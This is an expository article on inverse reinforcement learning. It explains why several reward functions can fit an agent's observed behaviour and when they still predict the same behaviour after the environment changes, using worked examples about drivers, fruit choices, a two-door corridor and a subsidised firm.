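# Predicting an agent's behaviour when several reward functions fit what it has done

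## Predicting an agent from goals that its behaviour only partly reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. An observer looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and assumes that the agent seeks a high long-run total of these numbers. The observer can then use the reward function to try to predict what the agent would do in a target environment, a new situation where nobody has watched it.

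Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a driver might cross a bridge to work every morning when it is both the quickest and the shortest route. If the city closes the bridge, a driver who wants to save time will take the ring road, while one who wants to travel the least distance will go through the centre. Watching the driver cross the bridge for another year would not show which of these the driver wants.

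Forecasts of this kind have practical uses. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) names taxi routes as one of the first things researchers tried to predict with IRL, and also lists pedestrian movements. Economists work on the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently developed similar mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and the recommendations built on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

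### Why infer a goal instead of copying the actions

If the target environment is much like the old one, it may be enough to record what the agent does in each state, without inferring a reward function. Rawat and Rust accept that models which only summarise behaviour can predict the effects of some changes, provided that enough similar changes have happened before. Their counterexample is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate much, so past behaviour alone gives little idea of what Danes would do under a low tax. Economists therefore used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same people would do at other rates. These predictions are only as good as the inferred preferences, but a record of past purchases alone could not have produced them.

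Smaller changes can also make copied behaviour fail. Arora and Doshi note that a little more noise in the outcomes of actions may make a learned rule of behaviour unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function carries over, and at most needs extending to any new states. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that has to operate in the real world but learns from demonstrations in a simulator, where they are easy to collect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model built on the old rules changes too.

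All of this assumes that the environment changes but the reward function does not. Under that assumption, the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes.

### The terms, in words and in symbols

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the agent can be in and the actions open to it, and gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. For the driver, a state is a junction and an action is a turn. Chance comes in because a turn towards a crowded street may leave the car at the same junction for another minute. Leaving the reward function out for the moment,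 the environment is

M = (S, A, s₀, p, γ)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function r gives the number r(s, a) to action a in state s. Adding r to M completes the MDP.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and π(a | s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. The return is the total reward along one run of states and actions, with later rewards counting for less:

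G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. A reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return at γ = 0.9, but only about 0.001 at γ = 0.5. Because the policy and the environment may both involve chance, the agent can only aim at the expected return, which is the average of G over the runs that might occur. J(π, r, M) denotes that average for policy π.

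Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the landing state as well as the state and action. Within one environment, averaging such a reward over the landing states gives an equivalent r(s, a). But the average depends on the probabilities p, so two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another.

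Actions carry no information about rewards until the observer assumes some link between them. That assumption is the behaviour model. In the simplest one the agent is a perfect optimiser: its policy, written π_E, has the highest expected return of all policies. A soft-optimal agent instead maximises the expected return plus a bonus for randomness, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. The bonus in each state is

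λ × entropy, where entropy = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

with the sum running over the actions. Entropy is greatest when all actions are equally likely, and the positive number λ sets how much it counts. Later bonuses fade with γ just as later rewards do. Skalse and Abate name one more standard model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with the expected return from taking it and acting optimally ever after.

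In the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use, the agent optimises perfectly but sees things that the observer does not, such as a passing mood or a detail of the offer, as Rawat and Rust explain. Its choices look random only because the observer lacks this information. The choice probabilities have the same form as in models where the agent itself chooses randomly, so a forecaster can use the formula under either interpretation.

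The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the observations under the assumed behaviour model. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as "the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing", where "expert" is the field's usual word for the agent under observation. For a perfect optimiser,

F = { r : J(π_E, r, M) = max J(π, r, M) }

with the maximum taken over all policies π.

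### Why the observations do not single out one reward function

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found so many that they called the problem degeneracy. Cao and colleagues trace the observation back to a paper of Russell's from 1998. The standard illustration is a constant reward. Suppose that every action in every state pays the same amount k. The return is then

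k + γk + γ²k + … = k / (1 − γ)

whatever the agent does. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, a driver who goes to work collects 10, and so does a driver who circles the car park all day. Every policy is optimal, the observed one included, so the constant reward always belongs to the feasible set of a perfect optimiser. As a basis for prediction it is useless, since it permits any action anywhere.

Even unlimited data of the same kind would leave more than one reward function in the feasible set, a problem called partial identifiability. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the observer can count how often it takes each action there, and these frequencies converge to the agent's policy. But many reward functions fit even an exactly known policy.

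Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reasons why several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. They regard two as superficial, though no number of experiments removes them. The first is that a constant reward fits any behaviour. The second is that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states describe the same agent as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The ambiguity about the driver on the bridge is more serious, because saving time and saving distance are different goals that lead to the same route in the only environment observed. A forecast based on the wrong goal can fail once the bridge closes.

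*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the constant-reward example makes IRL look more hopeless than it is, because the example requires a perfect optimiser. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward has only the bonus for randomness to maximise, so it takes all actions equally often. An observer who sees an agent of this kind favour one action can therefore rule out a constant reward. This is correct, but it rules out only the most extreme case. Cao and colleagues proved that infinitely many reward functions fit a soft-optimal agent's policy, and a recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed".

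Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by selecting one reward function by a rule of thumb, such as preferring the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the general practice of picking one member of the feasible set and treating it as the true reward function. The selected function may be far from the true one, and the usual methods don't estimate how much harm that would do. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure this harm in the specific application for which the observer needs the reward function.

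### Three things an observer may have to supply

An observer can forecast the agent's behaviour by giving a probability to each action it might take. The usual measure of error is log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action the agent took. With natural logarithms, the log-loss is 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, 0.69 if it was 0.5, 4.6 if it was 0.01, and infinite if it was 0. Log-loss therefore heavily penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong. If the agent acts at random, the observer averages the loss over its actions. *Computational Rationalization* (2013) scores predictions of strategic behaviour in this way.

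Sometimes the observer must estimate a number, such as how strongly the agent prefers one course of events to another. For two courses ω₁ and ω₂, the true value is the difference between their returns, G(ω₁) − G(ω₂), and the error of an estimate x is the absolute difference between x and that value.

The observer may also have to act for the agent, as a program does when it drives somebody home. The output is then a policy x for the target environment M′, and the error is regret, the amount of reward that x loses against the best policy for the true reward function:

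regret = max J(π, r, M′) − J(x, r, M′)

A policy with little regret may still be a poor prediction of what the agent does, as measured by log-loss. Suppose a driver finds two routes almost equally good. A program that takes the slightly worse one has a regret close to zero. But a forecaster who gives that route a probability of 0.99 and the better one 0.01 has a log-loss of 4.6 if the driver takes the better one.

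Arora and Doshi explain why an inferred reward function can't be judged by its distance from the true one without considering how it will be used. Changing the units can make a large difference to a reward function's values without altering optimal behaviour, while a small difference at a few states can alter that behaviour a great deal.

### An apple, a banana and a cherry

This example has all these parts and is small enough to work by hand. An agent values an apple at a, a banana at b and a cherry at c, where a, b and c are unknown numbers between 0 and 1. Having nothing is worth 0. The agent is a perfect optimiser and values a gamble at its expected reward. Each choice is over in one step, so the discount factor has no effect and the return is the value of what the agent gets. The target environment is a new menu, {apple, cherry}, and we want to predict which fruit the agent picks.

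The limits of 0 and 1 set a scale and bound the possible losses. Halving a, b and c would leave every choice unchanged but would halve the difference a − c, so the strength of a preference is undefined until somebody fixes a scale. Lazzati and Metelli note that without an upper limit, the worst-case regret of any policy would be infinite.

To illustrate the errors, suppose that a = 0.6 and c = 0.9. The agent then takes the cherry, and an observer who thought the apple more likely would score as follows.

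| Output | The observer's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each action | apple 0.7, cherry 0.3 | log-loss: −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 |
| Strength of preference, a − c | 0.1 | absolute error: 0.4, since a − c = −0.3 |
| Policy to carry out for the agent | take the apple | regret: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

In fact the observer knows none of the values, and has only watched two choices. Offered an apple or a banana, the agent took the apple. Hence a is at least b; it need not be greater, because an agent that likes both equally might take either. Then the agent could have an apple for certain, or toss a fair coin for a cherry and get nothing if it lost. The toss is worth ½ × c + ½ × 0 = c/2, and the agent again took the apple, so a is at least c/2. The feasible set contains every triple of values that passes both tests:

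F = { (a, b, c) : a ≥ b, a ≥ c/2, and a, b and c all lie between 0 and 1 }

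## Working out which reward functions fit the observations

Each choice in the fruit example takes one step, so the observer can write it directly as an inequality. In a longer task, the agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the rewards it leads to later, and the behaviour reflects only the sum of the two. Cao and colleagues call separating them the fundamental challenge of IRL. The feasible set contains every reward function that divides the sum in a way the observations allow.

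### One formula for three behaviour models

Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the most the agent can expect to collect from s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be what it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as well as it can. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where E averages over the next state s′ with the probabilities p(s′ | s, a). The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) compares the action with the value of the state. Replacing Q by A + V and rearranging gives

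r(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Every reward function satisfies this equation. How much the observer learns about A depends on the behaviour model.

A perfect optimiser takes only actions with the highest Q, and V(s) is that highest value. So A is 0 for the actions it takes, and can be 0 or any negative number for every other action.

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where a larger β means noisier choices. V(s) is still the highest Q, because this model values actions as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. Dividing the probability of a by that of the likeliest action and taking logarithms gives

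A(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / max π(· | s) )

For a soft-optimal agent, V also counts the bonuses for randomness. In each state the agent picks the probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − λ Σ q(a) log q(a)

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). The maximum itself is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), so that π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ) and

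A(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

We still have to check that V can be any function of the state. In the first two models, if we choose any V and build r from the formula, the best action in each state has A = 0, so the highest value of r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] is V(s), as required. Cao and colleagues proved that V can also be any function of the state for the soft-optimal agent. They showed that the largest gap, across all states, between the chosen V and the value function that r produces is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the gap is zero everywhere.

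They also reach the same answer by counting. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. A policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The 100 missing numbers are the values V(s), one for each state.

### Why V leaves no trace in the behaviour

Suppose a driver can stay at home or drive into town, and once in town can see a film, have a meal or do nothing, after which the day ends. The driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 and γ = 0.9. After watching for a very long time, the observer knows how often the driver takes each action and computes the advantages from these frequencies. The advantages don't determine V(home) or V(town). The table shows the results for two values of V(town), with V(home) = 9 in both cases.

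| State and action | Frequency | Advantage | Reward if V(town) = 10 | Reward if V(town) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: stay | 14.2% | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Home: drive into town | 85.8% | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Town: see a film | 66.5% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Town: have a meal | 24.5% | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Town: do nothing | 9.0% | −10 | 0 | −5 |

With V(town) = 10, the driver doesn't care about driving and likes what there is to do in town, whereas with V(town) = 5, the driver enjoys the drive and finds town itself a little unpleasant. But going to see a film returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward function and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the second. Each of the other plans also has the same return under both, so the two reward functions produce exactly the same frequencies.

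The general reason is that the V terms cancel along any run of states:

(V(s₀) − γV(s₁)) + γ(V(s₁) − γV(s₂)) + γ²(V(s₂) − γV(s₃)) + … = V(s₀)

Adding V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] to the reward function raises the expected return of every policy by the same amount, V(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. This kind of change is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves optimal policies.

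Economists had the corresponding result for inference long before machine learning researchers did. John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines is a standard example of dynamic discrete choice, and in 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that behaviour in such models does not determine the rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates their theorem: two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping. A soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities have the same form, so Cao and colleagues rediscovered the result in 2021, in different terms and with an explicit formula for the whole set of reward functions that fit.

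If the reward depends on the state but not on the action, the observer can narrow it down further. Then λ log π(a | s) − γ E[V(s′)] has to be the same for all actions in a state, and these extra equations determine V up to a constant if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), had already worked out when the reward can be recovered for certain classes of tasks, and Cao and colleagues generalised their results. But the restriction is strong. In the table, it would require seeing a film, having a meal and doing nothing to have the same reward.

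### States and outcomes the observer never sees

For a perfect optimiser, the feasible set is larger than potential shaping alone would make it, because the observer knows only the sign of most advantages. It grows further if the agent never enters some states. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can be optimal from the starting state even if it would choose badly in states it never reaches. The observer doesn't know which action has advantage 0 in an unvisited state, so the rewards there could be anything, provided that r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] doesn't exceed V(s) for any action a that would lead there from a visited state s. For example, a perfect optimiser who always stays at home might love or hate the films showing in town. The observer learns only that the drive and the best thing to do in town are together worth no more than staying in.

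Observations of a noisy agent have fewer gaps, because the agent takes every action with some probability. Cao and colleagues show that if a soft-optimal agent can get from any state to any other, it will try every action in every state infinitely often. States the agent cannot reach stay unobserved, however noisily it acts.

More reward functions fit the observations if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this freedom S′-redistribution. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent will behave identically whether the reward is 0 in one and 10 in the other, or 5 in both. If the action has probability 0 of leading to a state, the reward for landing there can be any number.

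### What a kind of data can and cannot tell apart

Skalse and colleagues turn these observations into a general method. They treat a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function to what the observer would see with unlimited data. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ are indistinguishable if f(r₁) = f(r₂), so f sorts all reward functions into groups whose members are indistinguishable. The observer can learn which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is. An application, such as computing a policy, is likewise a function g of the reward function. The data suffice for the application if, within each group, g gives the same result for every reward function.

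This lets researchers compare data sources before collecting any data. If one source can be computed from another, it can't distinguish between reward functions that the other can't. For example, how often an agent takes each action determines which action it takes most often, so a record of only its most common actions can't be more informative than a record of the frequencies.

Skalse and Abate used the method to classify the three behaviour models. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent determines its reward function except for potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects how the agent would rank policies in the observed environment, so the observer can recover the complete ranking there. A perfect optimiser reveals much less. If it picks an apple over a banana and a cherry, we don't learn how it ranks the other two. Skalse and Abate prove that a perfect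 optimiser's policy normally leaves part of the ranking unknown, and that it always reveals the complete ranking only in an environment with one state and two actions.

If the agent likes two actions equally but always takes the same one, the observer can't know that the other is also optimal, and so can't even recover the set of optimal policies. In the fruit example, if we knew that the agent sometimes takes each of its favourites, we could conclude that a > b and not only that a ≥ b.

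### Combining evidence from several sources

Each source of data has its own feasible set, and a reward function that explains everything must belong to all of them. The observer therefore takes the intersection

F = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ F₃ ∩ …

This is valid if the same reward function lies behind all the data and the observer has the right behaviour model for each source.

The feasible set of the fruit example is such an intersection, with one test from each menu. Nothing follows a choice, so the formula reduces to reward = A + V(menu). We can combine the tests only because we assumed that an apple is worth the same on both menus. The test a ≥ b alone leaves half of the cube of all triples between 0 and 1, and adding the test a ≥ c/2 reduces this to 11/24.

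A soft-optimal agent would narrow the set far more. Suppose that λ = 0.1, and that in many repetitions the agent takes the apple over the banana 88% of the time and over the toss 73% of the time. Then

a − b = 0.1 × ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 0.2

a − c/2 = 0.1 × ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.1

and the feasible set shrinks to a line segment, on which a runs from 0.2 to 0.6 while b = a − 0.2 and c = 2a − 0.2. The noise helps because it shows how strong each preference is. The running example keeps to the perfect optimiser and its larger set.

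The observer can also ask the agent to compare two courses of events. An agent that prefers ω₁ to ω₂ supplies the constraint

G(ω₁) ≥ G(ω₂)

which is a linear inequality in the rewards, like those from a perfect optimiser's choices. If our agent also said that it would rather have a banana than the toss for a cherry, that would add b ≥ c/2 and leave 7/24 of the cube.

Comparisons can detect potential shaping that can't be detected from behaviour. Shaping adds V(s₀) to the return of every run that starts in s₀, so comparing two complete runs can detect it only if they start in different states. We could ask the driver to compare a day that starts in town, with nothing to do, and a day at home. Under the reward function with V(town) = 10, both days are worth 0. Under the one with V(town) = 5, the day in town is worth −5. The driver's answer can therefore distinguish the two reward functions,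 which we couldn't do by watching this driver, however long we watched. However, if the driver says only which day is better, we still can't tell whether all rewards have been multiplied by the same positive number.

Another possibility is to watch agents with the same reward function in different circumstances. Suppose a second driver shares the first one's reward function but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. If V(town) = 10 for the first driver, the second stays at home 27% of the time. If V(town) = 5, the second enjoys the drive itself and doesn't have to wait for that enjoyment, so he or she stays at home only 20% of the time. The second driver's behaviour therefore shows which reward function is right.

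Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, can determine the reward of a soft-optimal agent up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition. The two agents have separate value functions V₁ and V₂, but both must lead to the same r:

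λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)]

With n states, these are linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to all rewards always gives another solution, so at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. The reward is unique up to that constant exactly when 2n − 1 of them are. If only the discount factors differ, this condition is the same as the one for recovering an action-independent reward from a single agent.

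### Estimating the set from finite data

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the policy π exactly. In practice the observer estimates π, and often p as well, and puts the estimates into the formula. Because the formula contains log π, errors in the probabilities of rare actions change the estimated reward most. With λ = 1, estimating a probability as 0.02 instead of 0.01 changes the reward by 0.69, while estimating 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes it by only 0.02. If an action never appears in the sample, simple counting gives it probability 0 and a reward of minus infinity. Statistical theorems therefore usually assume that every probability is above some positive minimum.

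Early work on sample sizes asked how much data it takes to estimate the whole feasible set, either with a simulator that the observer can query at will or from a fixed log of behaviour. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a soft-optimal agent and estimate a single member of the set, the one with the smallest average squared reward. They describe each state by d numbers, and assume that Q varies smoothly with them, to a degree m. After N observed steps the squared error is of the order

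N^(−2m/(2m + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, which suggests that a cleverer method wouldn't help much. For m = 2 and d = 4, halving the squared error takes four times as much data. For d = 20 it takes 64 times as much. The error is an average over the states the agent visits, so it can be small while the estimates for rarely visited states are poor.

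Stronger assumptions about the reward function make the task much easier. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that it is a weighted sum of a fixed number of known features, such as journey time and distance, and estimate the weights. With n observed runs, the squared error of the weights falls as 1/n, as does the excess log-loss, which is the extra log-loss from forecasting a run with the estimated weights instead of the best available ones. Earlier guarantees for the excess log-loss fell only as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold would take a hundred times as many runs instead of ten times as many. The agent need not visit every state, because the error counts each combination of weights only as far as it affects the behaviour. This measure suits an observer who wants to forecast in the same environment, but a weight that hardly matters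 there may matter a great deal in another.

Some questions can be answered without choosing V. If we set V = 0 everywhere, the formula for a soft-optimal agent becomes r = λ log π, so the logarithm of the policy is a feasible reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this reward function to estimate how much better one policy is for the agent than another. This difference is the same under every feasible reward function as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor do not change. The method also provides confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods generally lack. These intervals account for errors from limited data but not for the ambiguity in V, which more data does not reduce.

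### Fixing one action's reward at zero

To obtain a single reward function, the observer has to add a condition that determines V. Economists usually choose one action in each state, the anchor, and set its reward to zero. For a soft-optimal agent with anchor action a₀ the formula then becomes

V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − λ log π(a₀ | s)

with the next state drawn as if the agent had taken a₀. Because γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, and with V in hand the formula gives all the other rewards. Kang attributes the result to Magnac and Thesmar. In Rust's model the anchor is replacing the engine.

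Other conditions work equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the observer set the value of any weighted average of the rewards in each state, which is useful when no action is an obvious reference point. In medicine, for example, the observer could use records of patients' outcomes to set the average reward of standard care. The method first estimates the policy, which is an ordinary classification problem, and then solves an equation like the one above by regression. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered the reward more accurately than an earlier method that relied on an anchor, and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

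Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is right for the observed environment, where any feasible reward function will do. But saying that the anchor's reward really is zero in every state makes a claim about the agent, which no record of its behaviour can test. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that feasible reward functions generally stop agreeing on how policies compare once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

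The two reward functions in the driver's table are two normalisations of the same behaviour. If doing nothing in town has reward zero, V(town) is 10, and if having a meal has reward zero, V(town) is 5. Suppose roadworks turn the driver back before town, so that the day ends with the drive. Under the first normalisation, setting out is worth 0, the same as staying in, so the driver does each half the time. Under the second, setting out is worth 4.5, so the driver sets out about 71% of the time.

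## Checking whether the remaining reward functions predict different actions

The driver's two reward functions predict the same actions on every ordinary day but different actions once roadworks block the way into town. An observer who only wants to forecast ordinary days can ignore the difference between them. Before choosing among feasible reward functions, the observer should therefore check whether the choice changes the prediction.

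Whether a reward function is good enough depends on its use. Skalse and Abate point out that a program that only imitates an agent can use a reward function that misrepresents the agent's motives, as long as the imitation is good, but a researcher who wants to understand those motives needs an accurate one. In either case, ambiguity is harmless if all feasible reward functions are equivalent for the intended use.

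In the fruit example, every feasible triple has a ≥ b, so on the menu {apple, banana} we can predict the apple, unless the agent likes both equally. On {apple, cherry} we can't predict the choice yet. The triples (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) both pass the two tests, but the agent would take the apple under the first and the cherry under the second.

One disagreement is enough to show that a prediction is open. Failing to find one proves nothing, because the feasible set contains infinitely many triples, so we have to derive the prediction from the observations. For example, suppose the agent can have an apple or enter a draw with equal chances of a banana, a cherry and nothing. It has never faced this choice, but we know that a ≥ b and a ≥ c/2, and therefore

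a = a/3 + 2a/3 ≥ b/3 + (2/3)(c/2) = b/3 + c/3

which is what the draw is worth. The apple is at least as good. A theorem called Farkas's lemma guarantees that this method misses nothing: if one option is at least as good as another under every feasible triple, we can always prove it by multiplying the observed inequalities and the limits of 0 and 1 by non-negative numbers and adding them up.

An observer can sometimes use a feasible set to answer one question but not another. We know that the agent will take an apple over a banana, but the strength of that preference, a − b, could be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, for the soft-optimal agent with λ = 0.1, the feasible set is a line segment on which a − c = 0.2 − a. Since a is at least 0.2, the agent never likes the apple better than the cherry, so an observer who has to name one fruit can safely name the cherry. But the probability that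 the agent takes the cherry is 50% if a = 0.2 and 98% if a = 0.6, so the observer can't determine that probability from the feasible set.

### Swapping two rooms

When only the set of available options changes, each option still leads to the same outcome. Predicting what the agent will do is harder when the same actions lead to different outcomes than before.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to room x and the right door to room y, and the task ends after the agent visits either room. Since every run is this short, we can set γ = 1. We see the agent go left, which two reward functions could explain. Reward 1 gives 1 for going left and 0 otherwise. Reward 2 gives −1 for going left and 2 for being in room x. Then somebody swaps the rooms, and the agent knows it.

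| Layout and reward function | Return from going left | Return from going right | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, reward 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| Original, reward 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 | left |
| Swapped, reward 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| Swapped, reward 2 | −1 | 2 | right |

In the original layout, the two reward functions differ by potential shaping. Subtracting reward 1 from reward 2 leaves −2 for going left and 2 for being in room x. This is V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], where V is 2 in room x and 0 everywhere else. Compared with reward 1, the agent receives 2 less under reward 2 on its way into room x and 2 more inside, so the total is the same.

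After the swap, an agent that goes left loses 2 and never gets it back, while one that goes right gains 2 without first losing it. The difference would be potential shaping in the new layout only if the penalty moved to the right-hand door, but the reward function attaches the penalty to the action of going left.

Noise in the agent's choices would not help us tell the two reward functions apart in the original layout, because a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 goes left 73% of the time under both. After the swap, it still goes left 73% of the time under reward 1, but only 5% under reward 2.

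### Which changes leave the behaviour predictable

After some changes to the corridor, both reward functions still predict the same action. If we keep the original layout and give the agent an extra reward of 3 for going right, then going right returns 3 and going left returns 1 under both functions, so both predict that the agent goes right. The predictions differ if room x loses three quarters of its value to the agent. Under reward 1, the room was worth nothing, so the agent still goes left. Under reward 2, going left now returns −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the agent goes right.

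*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a theorem that states exactly when such predictions are possible. Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual, and say that the data identify it if every model that fits the data gives the same prediction. Kang proves that dynamic discrete choice models are equivalent to models of soft-optimal agents, so the theorem applies to those agents too.

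We can state the condition in terms of potential shaping. Any two feasible reward functions for a soft-optimal agent differ by V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] for some V. The planned change turns each of them into a new reward function, and may also change the transition probabilities. The two still predict the same behaviour exactly when the difference between their new versions equals

W(s) − γ E′[W(s′)]

for some function W, where E′ averages over the next state with the new transition probabilities. The behaviour is predictable if this holds for every pair of feasible reward functions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues write the condition as a matrix equation. If the new rewards are a linear function of the old ones, the equation contains only the planned change, the discount factor and the old and new transition probabilities, so an observer can check it without estimating any rewards.

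The table lists the main cases. In each, everything else stays the same.

| Change | Can the observer predict the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Remove an action | Yes, if the other actions still lead to the same states |
| Add an action | Only in special cases, such as when its rewards and transition probabilities are the same weighted average of those of existing actions |
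| Change rewards by a percentage | Yes if the percentage is the same everywhere; otherwise only under restrictive conditions |
| Change where actions lead | Only under restrictive conditions |

We can predict the effect of adding known amounts to the rewards because those amounts cancel when we compare the two new reward functions, leaving the old difference. This was already known, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling all rewards or shifting them all equally, it is the only change to the rewards whose effects are predictable whatever the transition probabilities are. The observer must know the amounts in advance, so a €500 grant qualifies but a 10% discount on an unmeasured cost does not.

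Even the field's standard example, Rust's model of bus engine replacement, has this problem. Rust used it to predict how often the company would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data do not determine the answer if the cost rises by a percentage and may depend on the old engine's mileage. Rust got an answer by assuming that the cost is the same at every mileage and that running a bus with a new engine costs nothing.

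None of this carries over to a perfect optimiser, because we cannot tell from its choices how strong its preferences are. We know only that a ≥ b, so if we add a bonus of 0.1 to the banana, we can no longer say whether the optimiser prefers the apple. For the soft-optimal agent, we know that a − b is about 0.2. The bonus reduces the difference to about 0.1, so with λ = 0.1 the agent takes the apple about 73% of the time.

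### A subsidy that appears to discourage entry

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, and a firm that leaves gets a scrap value of 10 for its equipment. A firm in the market pays a fixed cost of 5.5 per period and earns a profit that depends on whether demand is high, medium or low. The discount factor is 0.95. The observer knows the profits before fixed costs, how demand changes and exactly how often the firm takes each action, but not the entry cost, the scrap value or the fixed cost.

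Potential shaping adds a constant c to the value of starting a period in the market. The scrap value then rises by c, the entry cost rises by 0.95c and the fixed cost falls by 0.05c, while the firm's behaviour stays the same. Researchers usually fix c by setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. A scrap value of zero requires c = −10, which makes the entry cost 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so the firm would be paid to enter. A fixed cost of zero requires c = 110, which raises the entry cost to 113.5 and the scrap value to 120.

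Now suppose the government subsidises entry, either with a grant of 0.9 or by paying 10% of the entry cost. For the real firm, whose entry cost is 9, these policies are the same.

| Policy and decision | No subsidy | True effect | Predicted with scrap value 0 | Predicted with fixed cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of 0.9: firm enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 10% subsidy: firm enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
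| 10% subsidy: firm stays when demand is medium | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

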